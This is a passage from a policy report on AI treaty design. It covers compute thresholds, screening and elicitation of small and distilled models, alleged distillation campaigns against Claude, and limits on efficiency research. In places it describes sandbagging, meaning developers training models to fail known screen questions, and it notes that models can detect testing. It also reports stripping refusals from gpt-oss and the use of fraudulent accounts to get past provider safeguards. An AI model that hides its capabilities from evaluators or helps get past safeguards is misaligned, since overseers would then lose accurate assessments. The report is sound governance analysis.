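According to an Epoch AI text archived by Longterm Wiki, a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the lag at under a year. Models that fit on such a chip have at most about 40 billion parameters. A 40-billion-parameter model would need more than 40 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models are probably below it. Many would still be above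 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek used as the base for its largest distilled Qwen model took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch cautions that developers of small models more often optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real tasks may be longer.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed to repeat known fraud and disinformation campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. These included a botnet the size of one active during the Brexit campaign, voice-cloning fraud and a business email scam that stole millions of dollars. A consumer computer could run nearly all of them. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that together sell second-hand for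 a few thousand dollars, would exceed even his upper estimates.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for every campaign he simulated, but he cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A treaty tier for fraud or persuasion would probably already contain many models below the compute line. Lowering the line would not solve this, because ordinary work such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures took more computing power than any of the campaigns. For such a tier, governments would have to rely mainly on defences against the fraud itself.

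### The chemical industry precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem. A plant that makes no scheduled chemical may still have equipment that could make one. Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex therefore covers plants that make unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, a very broad class. A state must declare any site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of them in the previous year. If the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the threshold is 30 tonnes per plant. Nerve agents and sulfur mustard contain these elements, so a plant that already handles them interests inspectors more.

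The inspectorate can visit only a small share of these sites. It chooses which ones by a random draw weighted by geography, what it knows about each site and proposals from member states. Inspectors check each site against its declaration and look in particular for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

An AI treaty could copy both features. It could set a lower declaration threshold for models with a characteristic linked to a hazard, as the Convention does for the three elements, and give every declared model some chance of a full test, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding one by staying below the line. The precedent is limited because a developer can copy a model to a laptop, whereas a chemical plant has an address and equipment that is hard to hide. Random selection is also better at deterring developers than at finding capable models. If 1% of 2,000 declared models are in a tier,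 and the authority can fully test 20 a year, it would find one such model every five years on average if it chose models with equal probability. The authority therefore needs evidence about which models should have a higher chance of selection.

### Triggers other than compute

The declaration of parent models proposed earlier would be one source of evidence. A model deserves a closer look if its teacher is in a listed tier, whatever the model's own compute. This trigger for review has to stay narrow because a popular base model has many descendants. According to the National Law Review, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have also built prominent models on Qwen. If one Qwen model entered a tier, a rule covering all its descendants could give the authority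 more models than it can review. The trigger would miss models whose developers conceal the teacher, models that reach a tier without a listed parent, and models whose teacher enters the list only later.

Public release is easier to observe. A treaty could require anyone who plans to publish a model's weights to notify the authority first, at least above some modest size. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that even a short notice period can be useful. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published preliminary results on 23 July, but they had time and access for only a few cyber tests and none in biology. A notice period of a month or two would allow more testing. A notice requirement would miss models that are kept for the developer's own use, sold privately or leaked, and it would be useless if the authority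 had no power to delay a release.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. A company's duties would begin when its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. They argue that a model's danger increasingly depends on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a rule based on one property of the model soon goes out of date. A rule for the whole company could also cover activities that no model test would detect, such as careless handling of secret training methods. It would have brought gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model, under supervision because OpenAI is a very large developer.

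Developer size is the wrong measure, however, for models that catch up cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for new risks at the frontier, where they count only five to ten US firms, and they do not claim it should be the only form of regulation. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model of June 2026, had 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to CAISI. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a treaty that copied this figure would have missed Z.ai. A small group that distils a specialist model from a downloaded teacher would fall even further below any workable spending threshold.

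A trigger based on hazardous training data could cover that group if the group trained on data such as detailed virology records. The case for this trigger is strongest for specialised biological models, which need little compute. For language models, the gpt-oss tests cast doubt on it. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the model's pre-training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but more biology in its training data, and found no clear difference in biology performance. The comparison involved only two models, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing it. Even so, a developer could truthfully report using no hazardous data and still have a capable model, especially if the model learned from a teacher or can search the web.

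Reports of misuse could be another trigger, but they come after the harm, and Puri notes that they rarely disclose which model the attackers used.

Each of these triggers misses a different group, so the authority should treat any one of them as enough reason for a cheap screening test. The results then determine which models get the full test.

### A worked example of a screen

A screen's sensitivity is the share of models in the tier that it flags, and its specificity is the share of models outside the tier that it clears. Suppose the triggers bring in 2,000 models, of which 20 (1%) are in the tier, and the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

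- It flags 18 of the 20 models in the tier and misses 2.
- It clears 1,881 of the other 1,980 models and flags 99.

Only 15% of the authority's 117 flagged models are in the tier. The screen is quite accurate, but harmless models outnumber the others so heavily that even a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than real finds. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

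| Case | Found | Missed | False alarms | Models left for the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 2 | 99 | 117 |
| Lower pass mark (98% sensitivity, 85% specificity) | 20 | Fewer than 1 | 297 | 317 |
| Developers hide capabilities (50% sensitivity) | 10 | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 5% of the models are in the tier | 90 | 10 | 95 | 185 |
| Flagged models take a second, independent screen | 16 | 4 | 5 | 21 |

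A second screen is the only change that makes the workload manageable for an authority that can run a few dozen full tests a year, but it doubles the number of missed models. This result is optimistic because it assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If both use written questions, a model that wrongly looked dangerous on the first will probably look dangerous on the second too. The second screen should therefore use a different kind of task, such as a short practical exercise with tools.

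The third row is the most worrying because a developer that trains its model to fail the known test questions can halve the screen's sensitivity without this showing in the results. This is one reason to keep the random draw. If the authority fully tests some of the models the screen cleared, it can estimate how many the screen misses.

Running the screen would cost little. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 32-step range, with a limit of 100 million tokens, costs about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Ten attempts by each of 2,000 models would cost about $920,000 at the higher price and $24,000 at the lower. The authority would spend far more on staff to set up 2,000 unfamiliar models, check that they run properly and read the results. The share of models in the tier will grow as the required compute falls, so after a year or two the authority might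 face the situation in the fourth row of the table.

### How a distilled model can score too high

The full test has to confirm or rebut the screen's result, and general benchmarks are a poor way to do that. The best public examples come from Chinese open-weight models, though outsiders do not know how much distillation contributed to each. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it scored an estimated 32%, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Anyone judging DeepSeek's model by the science questions alone would have greatly overrated its cyber ability.

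Known questions cause a similar error, since students may have trained on examples that resemble them. V4 Pro was about level with models released 2 months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but with one released 8 months earlier on the tests CAISI chose. CAISI fixed its selection in advance and included non-public tests. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in programming. It scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, which put it 6 points behind GPT-5.5. It scored 42% and was 36 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. PortBench is also harder for some US models, so the drop does not prove that Z.ai tuned its model to the public test. But an authority using only the public test would have thought the two models nearly equal.

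Tests that use written or short tasks can also overstate the ability of a model that cannot sustain long work. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks but did worse on the 32-step range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a non-frontier model. Kimi K3 made progress on many of the 41 browser vulnerabilities in ExploitBench but never gained full control of the target, which the best US models did in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain this. That would fit the older warning that student models can copy a teacher model's style without its competence. Less reinforcement learning on cyber tasks would explain the result equally well, and the institutes' assessment does not cover how Moonshot trained the model.

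The full test should therefore consist of new tasks, some of them long, drawn from the hazard itself or from harmless work that requires the same skills. In biology, a task could be to troubleshoot a failed experiment or find errors in an ordinary laboratory protocol, as in OpenAI's tests. The authority would need to keep its questions private and regularly write new ones, while keeping the old sets to measure the catch-up rate.

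### How it can score too low

Underrating a model is more dangerous for a treaty than overrating it, because it wrongly exempts the model from the tier's duties. The simplest cause is refusal. On one set of written biology questions, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline. A tester who took the first score to mean the model lacked ability would have been badly wrong. Safeguards also provide little protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

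Willingness to answer can also be mistaken for capability. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measures how often the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. In that test, GLM-5.2 complied more often than US models. The result is useful for assessing its safeguards, but it is no evidence that the model belongs in a biological tier.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and evaluators differ greatly in how much of it they do. OpenAI used its most effective training methods on gpt-oss but tested the rival open-weight models as they were, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge underestimates what those models could do. AISI made no special effort to improve its models' results and thinks its figures are slightly low. Even minor settings can matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics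 without a prompt its developer recommended. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' published scores before relying on its own results, to rule out faults in its set-up, a check any authority could do cheaply.

A treaty body cannot match OpenAI's effort for every flagged model. It could set a standard budget for further training, based on what each tier's likely misusers could afford. A few thousand dollars might be enough for lone amateurs, but the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study is more realistic for organised groups. The body might share the expense by requiring the developer to supply a version without refusals and to carry out further training under supervision. The body would also need to secure the resulting model, which would be more dangerous than the original.

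### Inference budget, tools and pass mark

The amount of computation a model may use during a test affects the result as much as many differences between models do. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-20b show this for a single set of weights.

| Test | Low effort | High effort | High effort with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 42.1% | 92.1% | 96.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
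| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 4.2% | 10.9% | 17.3% |

At low effort, this below-line model performs like one from 2024. Ansari finds that the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code of practice all base their thresholds on training compute and do not cover inference. A treaty's capability list must specify an inference budget, because whether a model can complete a task depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. More computation does not always help, though. Wallace and colleagues had copies of their fine-tuned model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results.

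CAISI's method is a useful model for stating a budget. It counts weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

The weights reflect that writing text costs more than reading it, and rereading it costs even less. A run with 300,000 output tokens, 1 million unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens would count as 730,000 weighted tokens (300,000 + 230,000 + 200,000). CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens for each hacking or PortBench task.

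An equal token budget still puts a cheap model at a disadvantage. One attempt at AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and the same money would pay for 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can retry after each failure cares about the chance of succeeding at least once for a given sum. The treaty should therefore state the budget in dollars as well as tokens, and should require testers to give the model the browser, code tools and other software an attacker could easily obtain.

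The pass mark must also account for repeated attempts. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in 1 of 10 runs, which would place it in the tier if the rule required a single success but not if it required success in half of all runs. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. With only ten runs, though, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A low pass mark makes sense for a cyberattack that is easy to repeat. A higher one is easier to defend for a biological weapon, where each failed attempt takes weeks and may expose the people involved.

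The published result should state all these choices. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The difference is small, but it could decide a case near the pass mark, and a developer who appeals needs to know which conditions produced the score.

### When to test again

A negative result applies only to the model that the authority tested, with the tools and budget used in that test. A distilled model may improve with later reinforcement learning, so its developer should have to report any such training and submit the new version. The treaty could require a new screen after any training aimed at reasoning, tool use or a listed hazard, however little compute the developer used. It could also require a new full test if the score rises by more than a set margin.

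For open-weight models, other people do the further training, and most of them will report nothing. The authority could test the most popular modified versions and repeat its own further training with current methods, perhaps once a year for any model that came close to a tier. It could retest models less often if they fell short by a wide margin. To set this margin, the authority should record how much earlier models' scores on the same hazard have risen with further training and better tools.

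## Restricting access to teacher models and to efficiency research

A treaty could also try to slow the fall in required compute, so that its compute threshold stays useful for longer. It could prohibit developers from distilling capable teacher models and could limit research into more efficient training. In the drift formula, the first measure removes a one-off saving and the second lowers the yearly rate.

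### What each restriction would buy

With a margin of k, a one-off saving of d from distillation and a yearly fall of g from everything else, the drift formula makes the line last

T = ln(k / d) / ln g

years. Suppose a capability first took 10^26 FLOP and the line is at 10^24, a margin of 100. If g is 9 and nobody can distil the first model, the line lasts ln 100 / ln 9, or 2.1 years. If research limits cut g to 3, it lasts 4.2 years. Three is the square root of nine, so this halves the rate on a logarithmic scale, and two years of progress then achieve what one year did before. The time doubles whatever the margin. The date at which the capability fits on 16 unmonitored H100 chips also moves, from 3.5 years after the first model to 6.9.

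The next table adds distillation. It assumes that the ninefold rate excludes distillation and that a restriction on teachers works perfectly.

| Restrictions in force | Distillation saves 5-fold | Distillation saves 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | No time at all |
| Teachers only | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Research only (9-fold falls to 3-fold) | 2.7 years | No time at all |
| Both | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |

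When distillation cuts the compute needed for a narrow skill a hundredfold, restricting efficiency research alone does not help, because a developer with access to the teacher model can train a student model that reaches the listed capability tier while staying below the compute threshold.

Even a partial limit on research helps, because any reduction in g makes the line last longer, but a restriction on teachers has to hold completely. If it holds for a year, the required compute in the example falls to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the teacher's weights then leak, a fivefold saving immediately cuts that to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as if there had been no restriction. A treaty would therefore have to protect every teacher in the tier, at every provider, until governments had defences ready.

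### How providers limit access to a teacher

A provider can restrict access by verifying identities, refusing service in some countries or reserving hazardous abilities for vetted users. It can also look for bulk querying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signs: very large volumes of requests concentrated on a few abilities, repetitive prompts, and content useful for training a model. A single such prompt looks harmless, so the provider has to compare requests across many accounts.

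A third measure is to hide the model's written reasoning and show the customer only a summary. This withholds the full reasoning, from which the R1 students learned so much. The last measure is to keep the weights and token probabilities private, which limits a distiller to methods that need only text. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation gets around the security US companies have built to protect their weights, so private weights are not enough by themselves.

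US agencies also advise providers to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. This makes the answers less useful as training data, but honest customers may receive them too.

All of these measures depend on telling distillers from other heavy users. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry-body brief, calls this particularly challenging because authorised distillation uses the same technique. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. A treaty's own testers would also be hard to tell from distillers, because they too send a model thousands of similar questions about one hazard, so the treaty would need to give them protected access.

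### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it identified the developers from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

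The September counts were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
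| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. Reuters puts the total at nearly 200 million in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times. DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to train the student models distilled from R1, and Anthropic says it saw almost that many pass through one part of Z.ai's operation in ten days.

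The totals are a poor measure of how much the student models learned, because they include requests in which Claude graded other models' answers or, according to Anthropic, served Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute.

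The US government has since made similar accusations. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It alleges that DeepSeek used distillation for both V3 and R1. DeepSeek had said earlier that any answers from OpenAI's models got into V3's data by accident. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusations (Bénin Web TV, 2026).

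Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. According to The Business Times, the company told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. This claim is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since a company can collect millions of answers and still get most of a model's improvement from its own engineers' work.

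Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges harvested to train it contain little about those subjects. If independent researchers confirm this, a provider trying to protect a hazardous tier would have to protect the model's general reasoning as well as block hazardous questions.

### Whether the restrictions have slowed anyone

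In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the reasoning data distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also gives Anthropic's claimed false-positive rate of less than 0.1%. If that is a share of legitimate requests, a service that handles a billion of them would wrongly block up to a million. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company says it has turned away significant revenue.

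Even the larger cut could leave enough exchanges to teach a model a narrow skill. If the 190 million exchanges shrank in the same proportion, between 1.9 and 19 million would remain, or about 2 to 24 times the size of the R1 set. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and the remaining exchanges may be of poor quality. But a developer who wants to imitate a frontier model across every subject loses far more from such a cut than one who wants a single ability. Companies also keep the data they collected before October.

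Reports from November suggest that the restrictions have hurt Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but did not. An unnamed source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that new US chip rules could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A source said the safeguards had slowed development at Moonshot, and another said the company expected the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

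These delays are weak evidence of how much distillation had contributed. Moonshot's forecast of a year depends on chips. It trains mostly on rented overseas chips, and on 19 November a US rule began to require licences for Chinese companies to use computing power in overseas data centres above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. Z.ai's planned model has about 3 trillion parameters, so it would have been hard to train on time in any case. The two causes are also hard to separate because large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, as Anthropic argued in February. A better test would compare developers that lost access to teacher models with similar developers that did not, where both kept their chips.

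ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, comes closest to a comparison. Its founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests a developer can manage without rivals' models, but one company's choice does not show how much the ban slowed it.

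All of this evidence concerns large companies that want to match frontier models in most subjects. Nobody has reported whether the safeguards stop a small group from distilling one hazardous skill, the case that would most often produce a model below the compute threshold.

### Incentives, law and China's objections

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argues that technical measures alone will probably not suffice. Even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, they are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, so governments might need broader policy tools. Later events partly support this. Anthropic's October figures suggest that one provider can do a lot to protect its own models. But The Business Times reports that Moonshot, having found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to use, has begun to distil Google's and Meta's.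 Anthropic saw the same behaviour at Z.ai, whose staff gave up on the well-protected Fable model and turned to an older Claude and another US company's leading model. A treaty restriction on access to teacher models would therefore be only as effective as the protection on the least protected teacher in each tier.

Existing law gives providers limited help against distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that mass distillation amounts to theft of trade secrets, because distillers receive the kind of output a legitimate customer could get. It says the case would be different if distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning, but it saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic's September report alleges that several companies did, so the argument may change. A treaty could avoid the question of ownership by prohibiting unauthorised distillation of any listed teacher on safety grounds.

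The White House has so far chosen to cooperate with industry. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, its memorandum of 23 April 2026 commits the administration to share information about distillers, develop best practices and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. In Senate testimony the same month, the policy researcher Toner (2026) favoured measures that also counter other threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping to monitor misuse. She also warned that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold safety information. Her warning applies to the practice of hiding a model's reasoning, which keeps it from distillers but also from outside testers, unless the provider grants them special access.

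China rejects the accusations. In July it called similar claims American "hegemonism", according to Bénin Web TV. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses such claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic's February announcement turned a dispute between companies into a matter of national security and used it to justify controls on chip exports to China, an argument Anthropic made openly.

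A treaty on this subject would not work without China, so its drafters would have to answer the suspicion that the rule protects an American lead. They could tie the restriction to a model's tier, so that it covers a Chinese teacher model on the same terms as an American one and lets vetted customers from any party to the treaty use both. The restriction would still burden Chinese developers more, because they publish more of their weights. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and supervised access to listed models could serve the same purpose.

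### When the teacher has open weights

Once a developer publishes a teacher model's weights, nobody can restrict access to its capabilities. No provider can check customers or notice bulk querying. Anyone with enough chips can run the model privately and use every method of distillation on it, which makes it a better teacher than a closed model of equal ability. Withdrawing the download does not affect existing copies.

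Restrictions can still protect, for a while, abilities that a stronger closed model has and the open one lacks. On the government estimates given earlier, open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year in cybersecurity, so if nothing else changes, restricting access to closed teachers protects a new cyber capability for about that long. Better safeguards could lengthen that period if distillation has been helping open-weight developers keep up.

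GLM-5.3 may show how a closed model's abilities become public. According to Anthropic's account in The Tribune, Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading US models to develop it, and a US government centre then assessed it as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity to date. If Anthropic is right, every later developer can take those capabilities from GLM-5.3 without going through a US provider. American developers also use open-weight teachers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

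A treaty that restricts teacher models would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of any model in a listed tier, including student models. It could do nothing about weights already published. If an open-weight model is in a tier when the treaty takes effect, drafters should assume that the full compute saving from distillation is available for that tier and set the margin accordingly.

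### The research limits in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and restricts research itself. It covers work that advances general AI capabilities and work that would undermine verification, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers. It puts some kinds of research under monitoring and bans others. The limits could later extend to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

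Inspectors check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only methods on the approved list. This prevents developers from using new methods at that scale, and an unlisted method in the code is evidence that somebody has done forbidden research. A secret project could still invent methods on its own chips, but using them in a large monitored data centre would expose the project.

The main argument for these limits is that the monitoring threshold would otherwise have to keep falling. The draft assumes that required compute falls threefold a year, so the largest cluster that can go unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in 2.5 years, or in 15 months if required compute fell ninefold a year. After that, inspectors would need to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

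They give two further reasons. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps, which give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer architecture alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold, or about two years of progress at their assumed rate. The second is that researchers might find an entirely different approach that needs far less compute, which would make a threshold based on current methods useless.

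### Verifying limits on research

Research is harder to observe than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states and companies comply, although a few serve more to prevent violations than to detect them.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Research leaves few physical traces |
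| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of research plans | Inspectors must know that they see all the relevant work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, checks on what models are asked to do | Covers only the chips that inspectors know about |
| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | Small pieces of knowledge leak easily |

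Much efficiency research needs little hardware. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Experiments of that size are too small for the MIRI draft's compute rules to catch. Inspectors are more likely to detect research on ideas that work only at scale, because developers have to test these on larger clusters.

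Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to matter. These programmes could follow the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for the financial violations they report, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review of code and of AI models' work, which would pass a case to a human inspector only when necessary.

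Capability tests could also reveal hidden research. If models suddenly reach a tier with less compute than the approved methods need, somebody has probably found a better method. A treaty body that already records the least compute used for each tier could make this comparison with little extra work. A mismatch could justify only an investigation, since nobody can predict precisely what a given training run will produce, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

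Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If the logarithm of each year's efficiency gain were proportional to research effort, a cut to 10% would slow progress from ninefold to 1.25-fold a year, and a tenfold margin would last more than ten years. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who continued would be unusually determined and could still exploit ideas others had found before the ban. But the treaty could halve the rate with a much smaller cut in research.

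### Objections to research limits

The limits would have to be very broad because efficiency gains come from many kinds of work. In Patel and Han's small-model experiment, better data saved far more compute than better training recipes did. With the recipe frozen at its 2019 version, better data alone would have improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year, compared with 1.57-fold for both together. A ban on new algorithms would therefore have barely slowed efficiency gains for runs of that size. A ban on better data is hard to define because ordinary cleaning of a dataset can count as an improvement. Scher suggests limiting the amount of machine-written text, its subjects, or the models that may write it, the last of which would amount to restricting teacher models.

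A treaty with listed tiers could adopt a narrower rule that restricts only research that makes small models better at a listed hazard. Authorities could review such papers before publication, and the rule would affect few other scientists. But it would miss general improvements that make small models better at everything, including the listed hazards. The rule would therefore slow the fall in the compute needed for a tier's capability only where progress depends on specialised work.

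These restrictions would hold science back considerably. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their agreement would forgo some beneficial abilities. Universities and small firms need efficient methods to train useful models at all, and an approved list would limit them to old methods in any run large enough to be monitored. Reviewers would have to judge plans in advance, although Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Computer scientists who now share code publicly would have to stop doing so in restricted areas.

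Some of the checks are also highly intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secured workplaces without personal devices, sting operations and polygraphs, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk and need no new technology, so a treaty could start with them. In the MIRI draft, the justification for the other checks has to be the danger of superintelligence. A treaty meant only to keep its compute threshold accurate has a much weaker justification, because its parties could instead lower the threshold, test more models or spend the money on defences.

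Automation could undermine even a well-designed system. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. Interviews and whistleblowers work only when a project involves people, and an automated project needs few or none. Intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring of people, but it covers only the chips that inspectors have found. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. If a model that can do efficiency research has open weights, neither restriction will hold for long, because anyone with enough hidden chips can use the model both as a teacher and to do the research.

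## Revising the two lists

Limits on distillation and research can at best slow the fall in required compute, so a treaty body would have to keep lowering its compute threshold and occasionally rewrite its capability tiers. It would need to do this much faster than older control regimes have. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 600 days to add one group of nerve agents to its schedules. After a delay that long, the compute threshold would be about 6 times too high if required compute fell threefold a year, and 95 times too high if it fell 16-fold.

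### What a delay costs

If the compute needed to reach a tier falls by a factor of g each year, and a revision takes D years, the old threshold is too high by a factor of g^D when the new one takes effect.

| Time the revision takes | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 360 days (chemical schedules, if no state objects) | 3 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 15 |
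| 600 days (the nerve agents) | 6 | 19 | 44 | 95 |
| Two years | 9 | 36 | 100 | 256 |
| Three years | 27 | 216 | 1,000 | 4,096 |

Suppose a capability needs 10^24 FLOP, the same as the treaty threshold, when a state proposes lowering the threshold, and the parties negotiate for two years. By then, the capability needs 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, 2.8 × 10^22 if it falls sixfold and 3.9 × 10^21 if it falls 16-fold. At the two faster rates, a developer could train the model in 90 days on the 16 H100 chips that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, so inspectors could no longer enforce the threshold the parties had negotiated.

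The body also has to allow for the delay when it chooses the new figure. If C is the least compute known to reach the tier on the day of the proposal, and the new line should last L years once it is in force, then

new line = C / (d × g^(D + L))

where d is any one-off saving from distillation that g leaves out. Suppose testers find a model in the tier that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, g is 10, d is 1 and the new line should last a year. If the revision takes six months, the line should be 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which inspectors can still enforce. If it takes two years, the line should be 3 × 10^21, which they can't.

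### How the Convention added Novichok agents

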